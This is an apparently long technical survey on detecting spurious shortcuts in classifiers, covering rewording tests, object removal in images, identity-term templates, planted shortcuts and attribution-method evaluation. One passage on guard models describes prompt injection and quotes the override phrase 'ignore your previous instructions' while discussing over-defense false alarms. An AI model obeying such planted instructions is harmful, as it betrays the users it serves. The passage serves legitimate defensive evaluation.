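Replacing a word with a synonym is the smallest rewording, but it tests very little. Classifiers often treat "terrible" and "dreadful" alike, so an unchanged output might only mean that one cue has replaced another. A more thorough rewording avoids this problem but also changes the length and other words, so the control edit matters more. Someone also has to check that the original label still fits the edited text.

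### Finding and testing text patterns with UNMASK

*UNMASK* automates the search for patterns and the rewording. Its main test uses MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must predict whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

The language model GPT-4o reads sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one rule returns true if the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a list. Qwen3-32B, a language model from a different developer, checks that the code matches the pattern's description. In the MNLI test, 5,000 pairs produced 625 candidate rules, and removing faulty rules and near-duplicates left 172.

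The next step uses the odds ratio to find rules that go together with a label. This is the odds of the label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false. If five out of six pairs that match a rule are contradictions, the odds are 5 to 1. If a third of the other pairs are contradictions, their odds are 1 to 2, and the odds ratio is 10. In 70% of the data, a rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant after a correction for the number of rules tested. It must then do so again in the other 30%. The method also discards rules that match nearly every example of a label or predict it poorly. It ranks the remaining rules by a combination of odds ratio, coverage (the share of a label's examples that match the rule) and precision (the share of matching examples that have the label), and keeps ten that do not overlap too much.

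At this point the rules are only correlations. A first screen, which takes little compute, checks whether the classifier still predicts a rule's associated label unusually often on pairs where the rule is true but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites matching examples so that the rule becomes false and the correct label stays the same. The program runs the rule again to confirm that it is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

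The method counts a pattern as used by the classifier if the edits lower the probability of its associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired t-test. Here p is the chance of seeing a change this large if the edits had no effect on average. Finding the patterns and generating the edits for MNLI cost about $10 in model fees.

The method confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on more text. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. Six of the patterns show the range of results:

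| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
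| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

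The changes are averages over three runs. They appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the patterns confirmed only on BERT.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed on both models. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its coverage and precision imply that only about six pairs matched the rule in the 30% of the data used for replication. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation, which passed with 421 edited pairs. With 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, by the paper's own estimate. An 80% chance at the required significance level would have taken roughly 120 pairs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether either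 model used the pattern.

The differences between the models are better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, so if the edits had changed the correct label, RoBERTa's output should have changed too. A change in meaning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the patterns confirmed only on BERT.

For the patterns that both models failed to ignore, it is harder to rule out that the rewriting itself changed the models' outputs, because the method has no control edits. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 edited sentence pairs, where the edits narrowed or softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Even a careful classifier should become less sure of a contradiction after such an edit. Rewriting the same pairs to a similar extent while leaving the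 pattern in place would show how much of the change comes from rewriting alone.

Another difficulty is that the program can verify that an edit removed particular words, but not that it removed the cue behind them. In a worked example from the paper, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may do so because no one knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The negation rule is now false only because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that treats the two alike would hardly respond to the edit, even if it relied heavily on negation.

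That one edit also removed four of the ten patterns at once. When several patterns occur together, the method normally removes them all and assigns each one the full change in probability. If removing four patterns lowers the probability by 12 points, each is assigned 12, although each may have contributed only 3. *UNMASK* acknowledges that the figures are therefore upper limits on each pattern's contribution. However, joint removal can detect redundant cues that separate removals would miss.

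A second test shows the effect of joint removal on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. All ten selected patterns passed on both models when removed jointly. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, and removing interjections lowered it by 24.3. When the edits removed interjections but kept the other patterns, the effect on BERT was no longer significant.

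In CivilComments, the search also found patterns that simple word counts would have missed. Six of the ten patterns contained words for groups of people, such as "black", "muslim" or "christian", while the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults.

### Why the sentiment test found nothing

The same method found no reliance in two collections of film reviews. It selected ten word patterns from each, with average odds ratios of about 5. After edits that kept the sentiment, BERT's output changed by an average of only 0.26 points on SST-2, which has short excerpts, and 0.67 points on IMDB, which has full-length reviews. None of the five patterns tested on SST-2 or the eight tested on IMDB met the criterion, and the rest had too few examples to test.

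The authors expected this, because words such as "terrible" and "excellent" express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The edits removed those words but kept the opinion, which the classifier still detected. A deletion test would probably have given a very different result. When Li and colleagues erased "masterpiece" from reviews, their sentiment network's loss rose steeply.

The paper also says that the models have learned to ignore these words, which overstates the result. The classifier may respond strongly to "terrible" and just as strongly to whatever replaced it. The experiment shows only that the classifier does not need these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. Because the experiment used one model and one training run, it is also a limited check on how often the method raises false alarms.

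### Removing and adding objects in photographs

For images, the equivalent of rewording a text is to add or remove one object while leaving the labelled object untouched. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) do this with SPIRE, a method introduced in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They trained a ResNet18 network to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined every object. The network detected the tennis racket in 86.6% of photographs that contained both a racket and a person, but in only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person.

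This gap does not prove that the network used the people, since rackets without players may also be smaller or partly hidden. SPIRE therefore covers the people, but not the racket, with grey boxes and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction changed in 63% of the photographs.

In one such photograph, the network failed to detect the racket after the researchers removed the person, and still reported a racket after they removed the racket. A gradient heat map of the photograph could have misled an investigator, because it suggested that the network was not relying on the person.

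Plumb and colleagues ran the removal test on about 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. In 29 pairs, removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Across all pairs, the prediction changed 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%, so grey boxes alone rarely had such a large effect. This is a useful but unmatched control, because a person takes up more space than most objects and often stands right beside the racket.

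The 29 pairs included some that a search for correlations would have missed. People appear in 54% of photographs with toothbrushes and in 54% of all photographs, so the two are practically uncorrelated, yet removing the people often changed the prediction for "toothbrush". The method also found a negative pattern, in which the network used a cat as evidence that there was no tie. In another experiment, the researchers built training sets with increasingly strong correlations between two objects. For 5 of 13 pairs, even a very strong correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on photographs where it no longer helped. Correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to rely on an object.

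SPIRE also uses edited photographs to repair the network. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs with rackets, 90 of which include people, and 100 without rackets, 10 of which include people. The method adds edited copies until there are 90 photographs of each kind: racket and person, racket only, person only, and neither, so that the presence of a person no longer helps to predict a racket.

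SPIRE covers people with grey boxes in 40 photographs and rackets in another 40, so half of the boxes appear with a racket and half without. If it covered only the people in racket photographs, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the network could learn the box as a new shortcut. SPIRE also pastes people into 40 photographs that contain neither object and rackets into another 40.

The researchers retrained the network's final layer on the full collection with edited copies for all 29 pairs. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the network ranks photographs with an object above those without it. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on photographs weighted so that the second object did not help predict the target, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original distribution. The difference in accuracy between photographs with and without the second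 object shrank by 14% when the target object was present and by 28% when it was absent, so most of the network's reliance on the second object remained.

The repair worked much better on a simpler task. A network that distinguished runways from streets changed its prediction for 50.7% of runway photographs when the researchers removed the aeroplanes. After retraining, average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on the weighted photographs and fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original distribution.

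### Swapping words for groups of people

Moderation systems have to distinguish insults about a group from ordinary mentions of it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, point out that in collections of abusive language, texts that contain words such as "gay" or "black" are more often abusive than other texts. A classifier trained on such a collection may flag "She makes me happy to be gay" because of the word "gay".

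In 2018, Dixon and colleagues introduced a test that puts many such words into the same sentences. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), which uses their code, lists templates such as "I am (identity term)" and "You are a (adjective) (identity term)". Changing the term should not change whether the sentence is toxic, so the investigator does not need a second model to check the label. If the outputs for two terms differ, the classifier is responding to the terms.

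Dixon and colleagues summarise the errors with the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags as toxic, and FPRᵢ is the same rate for sentences with term i. If the overall rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 8%, 10% and 35%, the FPED is 0.02 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.27. Adding a term never lowers the sum, so results from lists of different lengths are not comparable. Because the sum uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the classifier flags sentences with a given term more or less often than average, so the separate rates are more informative.

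A false positive rate also depends on where the moderator sets the threshold. If harmless sentences with "gay" score 0.55 and those with "tall" score 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 gives rates of 100% and 0%, while a threshold of 0.6 gives 0% for both. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore recommends measures that do not depend on a threshold. A simple measure of this kind for this test is the mean change in score between paired sentences.

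The wording of the templates also affects the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested a toxicity classifier with five templates based on Dixon and colleagues' work and 43 rewordings of them, such as "can be described as" instead of "is". Rewording lowered the false positive equality difference (FPED) from 7.69 to 5.78 but raised the corresponding measure for missed toxic sentences from 1.22 to 2.77. Among the original templates, the FPED ranged from 1.96 to 19.2.

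Seshadri and colleagues also used paired t-tests to compare male and female words in sentences about emotions. The test result changed for 13 of 40 rewordings, and one of them reversed the direction of the difference. A significant result from a single template therefore shows that the classifier responds to the words in that sentence, but it may not respond to them in others. Inserting thousands of names into the same template doesn't solve this problem, so an investigator should use many sentence forms, including some from real messages, and treat the sentence form as a source of variation when calculating the interval.

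### False alarms in moderation services and guard models

The same problem affects commercial systems. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, including Perspective API. They found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

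They also missed hate speech without obvious keywords, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people. Both kinds of error can come from relying on certain words, which leads a classifier to flag harmless comments that contain them and miss hateful ones that don't. Raising the threshold for flagging a comment would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the hate speech without obvious keywords.

Guard models, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs, have similar trouble with other words. Some look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a document or message. In an example from *InjecGuard* (2024), two such models, ProtectAIv2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard, classified a harmless sentence containing "ignore" as malicious. The paper calls this over-defense and introduces NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one,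 two or three words common in attacks.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several guard models on these prompts. Any flag is a false alarm:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's false alarms rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, and Llama Guard 4's rose from 0% to 2.65%. The percentages and counts imply 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's false alarms rose from 2 to 12 and Llama Guard 4's from 0 to 3. Granite's increase is unlikely to be chance, but Llama Guard 4's could easily be. The false-alarm rates of zero for LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, are informative only alongside its detection rate on real attacks, because a guard that never flagged anything would also score zero.

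These figures do not isolate the effect of the words, since prompts with three trigger words may differ from prompts with one in length or subject. *InjecGuard* also reports that ProtectAIv2's attention to "ignore" was unusually high, but attention to a word does not show how the output would change without it. An investigator could test the word's effect by rewording "You can ignore the noise from the fan" as "The noise from the fan is nothing to worry about", and rewording a different part of the same prompt as a control. They could also insert "ignore" into harmless prompts that the guard already accepts and check whether it then rejects them.

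## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Editing inputs tests a feature that someone already suspects. It does not show how often an attribution method misses a shortcut or highlights a feature that the classifier ignores. To measure those errors, researchers need a classifier with a known shortcut, so they plant one by adding a cue to the training data. They confirm that the trained model relies on the cue, then check whether a method or a person finds it.

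These experiments can test three abilities. The first is confirming that the classifier uses a cue the investigator already suspects, such as a hospital tag. The second is revealing a cue that nobody suspected. The third is showing that the classifier ignores a cue, even one that is plainly visible in the image. A method can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

### Planting a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. In their simplest design, one made-up word always goes with label 0 and another with label 1. In the "token in context" design, these words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present. In the "ordered pair" design, both words are present and the first one determines the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post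 of the same title about the same work, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first.

The researchers sampled existing texts, inserted the words at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these altered texts made each training set 20% larger. In the designs with more than one word, the researchers also put single planted words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a strange word alone would not mark a text as altered.

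Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data had to correctly classify nearly all new texts containing the shortcut, and BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% in every design. Models trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts, and they scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label.

With images, the cue can be a background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When the resulting network was shown test backgrounds with no animal in them, it predicted the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time.

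Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured a network's reliance on a cue with a "spurious score", the share of images that switched to the cue's class when the cue was added. They used only images that lacked the cue and that the network did not already assign to that class. This is an insertion test, like adding "regards" to emails that lack it. They treated a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

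Shortcuts in real data are rarely so absolute. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews to vary the strength of the cue. They trained GPT-2 on data in which one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" name into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

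When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted actor's name, the model misclassified every test review whose sentiment contradicted the name's label. When a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points. A method that finds an all-or-nothing cue might well miss one this weak.

Eshuijs and colleagues also changed the network's internal signals. They ran the network on positive reviews containing a random name and replaced some of its signals with those produced by the "negative" actor's name. Replacing the signals along one path, from an early layer to a few attention heads near the output, lowered accuracy by 11.0 points. Putting the actor's name in the text lowered it by 19.5 points. More than half of the shortcut's effect therefore passed through a small part of the network, which editing the text alone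 could not have shown.

### The problem with testing deletion by deletion

An easier way to test an attribution method is to delete the features it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. This needs no planted cue, but it is circular for methods that themselves rank features by deletion. Leave-one-out ranks features by exactly this drop, so no other method can beat it on the first deletion, even if the drop comes from missingness bias. With a planted cue, the right answer comes from the training data and a separate check, so any method can fail.

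In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed an alternative called remove and retrain (ROAR). The investigator removes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large drop suggests that the removed features mattered. Because the new network has trained on images with gaps, it should no longer make errors just because the gaps are unfamiliar. By this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

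Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is largely at fault. ROAR assumes that a new network trained without the important features will have little else to use. Suppose a pneumonia classifier uses only the hospital tag, but the typeface of the date also identifies the hospital. A correct explanation ranks the tag first. When ROAR removes the tag, the new network learns to use the typeface and accuracy stays high, so the correct explanation scores badly.

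They also identify a "Sign issue". ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and leaves those with negative scores, although these can contain a lot of information about the object. A feature can even get a negative score while supporting the right class. For example, suppose an animal's fur adds 1 to the logit for "husky" and 3 to the logit for "wolf". The fur supports "husky" but lowers its probability, because "wolf" gains more. ROAR would leave the fur in the picture for the new network to learn from.

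Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, so a good explanation should leave the new network with high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with brief further training of the last layer, which makes the test about 100 times faster in their example. They tried three gradient methods on three small image collections, removing 90% of each image. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random. When they kept the top-ranked 10% instead, integrated gradients did best on every collection.

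Cai and colleagues expected this from theory, and they take the agreement as support for the new test. This support is weak because nobody knew independently which pixels the networks used. The new test also fills removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. As in Carter and colleagues' experiment with 5% of the pixels, the choice of which pixels to keep could also reveal the class. Planting a cue avoids these problems, but only for the kinds of cue that someone thought to plant.

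### Confirming a known cue

For a planted shortcut of k words, Bastings and colleagues measured a method's precision as the share of its k highest-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. The table compares LIME, using 3,000 copies masked with an "unknown word" token, with a gradient method that scores each word by the length of its gradient vector. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Each figure is an average over three datasets.

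| Method | Model | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

LIME almost always found a single planted word, but only about three quarters of the words in the two-word shortcuts. The gradient method did better than LIME on BERT and much worse on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient method for BERT. An investigator who can only query a classifier cannot compute gradients but can use LIME, whose results differed little between the two models.

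The misses may have occurred because the planted label sometimes agreed with the review's real sentiment. In those cases, the rest of the review would still support the same prediction after the shortcut was removed. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so this agreement is probably not the main cause.

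LIME's precision depended heavily on its settings. For single-word shortcuts in BERT's toxicity classifier, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 masked copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 added little. For words in context in short film reviews, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 when it used BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest, as Hase and colleagues do, that this is because the mask token was absent from the labelled texts. Deleting words worked less well on average than replacing them. All of these results come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

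Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read, without planting any shortcuts. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

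For the birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the heat maps of 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise. One ideal map highlighted the whole background and none of the animal. The other weighted that background by the heat map the method produced for the same background without an animal.

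| Method | Similarity to the plain background map | Similarity to the weighted background map |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the background as the cue. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the two perturbation methods, scored close to most gradient methods. But VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, ranked near the bottom in one comparison and top in the other. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of ideal map, and scoring against the weighted map partly compares each method with itself.

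In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted less obvious cues (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For the hands, the network had to estimate the stage of bone development, and the tag appeared on the pre-puberty images. The study tested four attribution methods, all gradient-based: plain gradients; integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which alters how the gradient passes through the network. It did not test LIME, SHAP or occlusion.

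For known cues, Adebayo and colleagues compare the network's heat map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. They regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. The gradient methods could therefore confirm a visible tag but not a blurred background.

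Deleting small regions would probably fail on the blur, as it does on a sepia-toned photograph. But when the cue is known, editing it directly is simpler and more reliable than using a heat map. An investigator who suspects the blur can change the whole background at once and compare the outputs. The spurious score is computed this way, and it revealed the networks' reliance on blur when their heat maps did not.

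### Noticing an unknown cue

The best-known experiment on noticing a shortcut used LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more images, it predicted "wolf" if the image had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

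The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten images with the classifier's predictions, which were correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature.

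| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students changed their answer about snow, which is too many to be chance. But every student saw the explanations second, after thinking about the same ten images. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, and being asked the same questions again may have suggested that something was wrong. The study had no control group that saw the images twice without explanations, which would have measured this effect. It also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general suspicion of explanations.

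The conditions were also favourable, because nearly half the students had already thought of snow, both mistakes pointed to it, and snow is obviously not part of a wolf. The experiment is reasonable evidence that LIME helps trained people recognise a large, familiar cue, but much weaker evidence that it would help them recognise a faint mark on a radiograph.

Adebayo and colleagues' experiments were less encouraging. In 2020, they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The study also tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on the birds and dogs, but these participants saw heat maps from only three gradient methods.

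For a classifier without defects, the median ratings were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that the heat maps for the background classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, a sign that is absent when a shortcut produces correct predictions.

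The 2022 study had 200 participants, of whom about half had trained a machine learning model before. It warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method among them. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the investigator defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

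| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who got no warning gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. So the explanations may have made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants who saw influence functions gave the sound model the same rating as the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model.

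The experiments differed in too many ways to show that LIME works and gradients do not. The students in the wolf experiment had all studied machine learning, while 52 of the 200 participants had no familiarity with it. The cues, tasks and questions also differed. The students in the wolf experiment were asked how the classifier worked, which prompts people to look for a feature, while participants in the other two were asked whether to recommend it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

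Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps of a shortcut network and a sound one on images that lack the cue. High similarity is a concern because it means an investigator could not detect the shortcut from these heat maps. For the tag on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods.

The lower figures count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so these heat maps did differ. The difference would help only an investigator who had a sound network to compare against, and two sound networks trained from different random weights might also produce different heat maps. In any case, a heat map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

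This limitation applies fully to perturbation. Deleting words from an email cannot give "regards" a score if the email does not contain it, and better attribution scores cannot reveal a rare tag that is missing from the sample. An investigator looking for unknown cues therefore needs a sample that contains them, and must explain the class that each cue predicts.

### Clearing a sound model

A method that highlights the hospital tag for every network would confirm every shortcut that involves a tag, but it would also raise many false alarms. To measure these, Adebayo and colleagues tested sound networks, which ignored the tag, on images with the tag added. They compared the resulting heat maps with those of the shortcut networks for the same images. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.51 and 0.68.

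The experiment also compared heat maps from the networks that did not use the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, these networks' plain-gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, while those from the network that did use the tag scored 0.71. An investigator judging by these maps could easily have concluded that the wrong network used the tag.

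The 2020 study suggests one reason this can happen. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the top. With guided backpropagation and several related methods, the heat maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Such a map may mostly show what is conspicuous in the image, such as a tag, which has sharp edges and high contrast.

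Deletion should do better on this task. The 2022 study defined a network as sound if its predictions rarely switched to the tag's class when the researchers added the tag. By that definition, removing the tag and restoring the pixels underneath should rarely change the prediction either, because it is the same edit in reverse. This holds only for that replacement. A black patch over the tag could still lower the output through missingness bias. LIME also adds sampling noise. None of these experiments measured how often perturbation methods raise false alarms on sound networks.

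Ribeiro and colleagues tested an easier version of the task, in which a simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped predict the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes, so it did not help. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

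The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better classifier more often than the method that removed words one at a time, and it did best with submodular pick. However, a person could easily mistake a real feature for an artificial one, and the simulated user never did. The choice also shows only which of the two classifiers is better, and that one may still rely on some of the artificial features.

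A network that does not rely on one spurious cue may still rely on another. The sound networks in the 2022 study had passed tests for the tag, the stripes and the blur, but they could have relied on a cue that nobody planted. Among participants who saw only predictions, a warning about spurious signals increased suspicion without helping them tell which model deserved it. Those who were warned gave the sound model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who were not, while both groups gave the shortcut model a median of 4.

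## Correlation, reliance and reasons

The researchers who planted shortcuts knew which cues were spurious. An investigator with ordinary data doesn't know this and can make two errors. One is to conclude that the classifier uses a feature that is only correlated with something it does use. The other is to conclude that a feature is a reason for the label just because the classifier uses it.

*UNMASK* reported a strongly correlated pattern that neither of its models appeared to use. In trials with planted cues, some heat maps highlighted a tag that the network did not use. Even an exactly calculated Shapley value can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, depending on how the method removes features.

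### Two ways to average over a missing feature

Shapley methods usually remove a feature by averaging the classifier's output over other values of that feature. Interventional removal draws those values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining features, while conditional removal draws them only from inputs that match the remaining features. In a dataset about people, interventional removal can produce a four-year-old with a driving licence, while conditional removal always gives the child the value "no licence".

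Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small model. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and simply outputs x₁. In the data, each input is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the two are always equal. For instance, x₁ could record whether an email contains "regards" and x₂ whether it contains "kind", in an archive where every email has both words or neither. For an email with both, the average outputs are:

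| Features kept | Interventional removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. If the investigator keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ from the whole dataset, x₁ is 1 half the time and the average output is 0.5. If the investigator draws x₁ only from emails where x₂ is 1, x₁ and the output are always 1.

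With interventional removal, restoring x₁ adds 0.5 whether it is restored first or second, and restoring x₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With conditional removal, whichever feature is restored first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the model does not use x₂.

A model that outputs x₂ instead would get the same conditional scores, because the two models agree on every email in the archive. They would disagree on an email that contains "How kind of you" but not "regards".

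Conditional removal can also hide a feature that the model uses. If leave-one-out removes x₁ and keeps x₂, the conditional draw always restores x₁ = 1, so x₁ gets a score of 0. The same happened when a language model filled the gap after "Kind" with "regards".

### Arguments for intervention and for conditioning

SHAP was originally justified using conditional averages, but its software approximated them with interventional ones, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the right quantity to use, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by getting closer to the conditional average are mistaken. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. We learn something about x₁ when we observe that x₂ = 1, but setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁. A classifier's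 inputs cause its output because the program computes the output from them, so the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it. Janzing and colleagues limit this causal claim to the program and don't extend it to the world outside.

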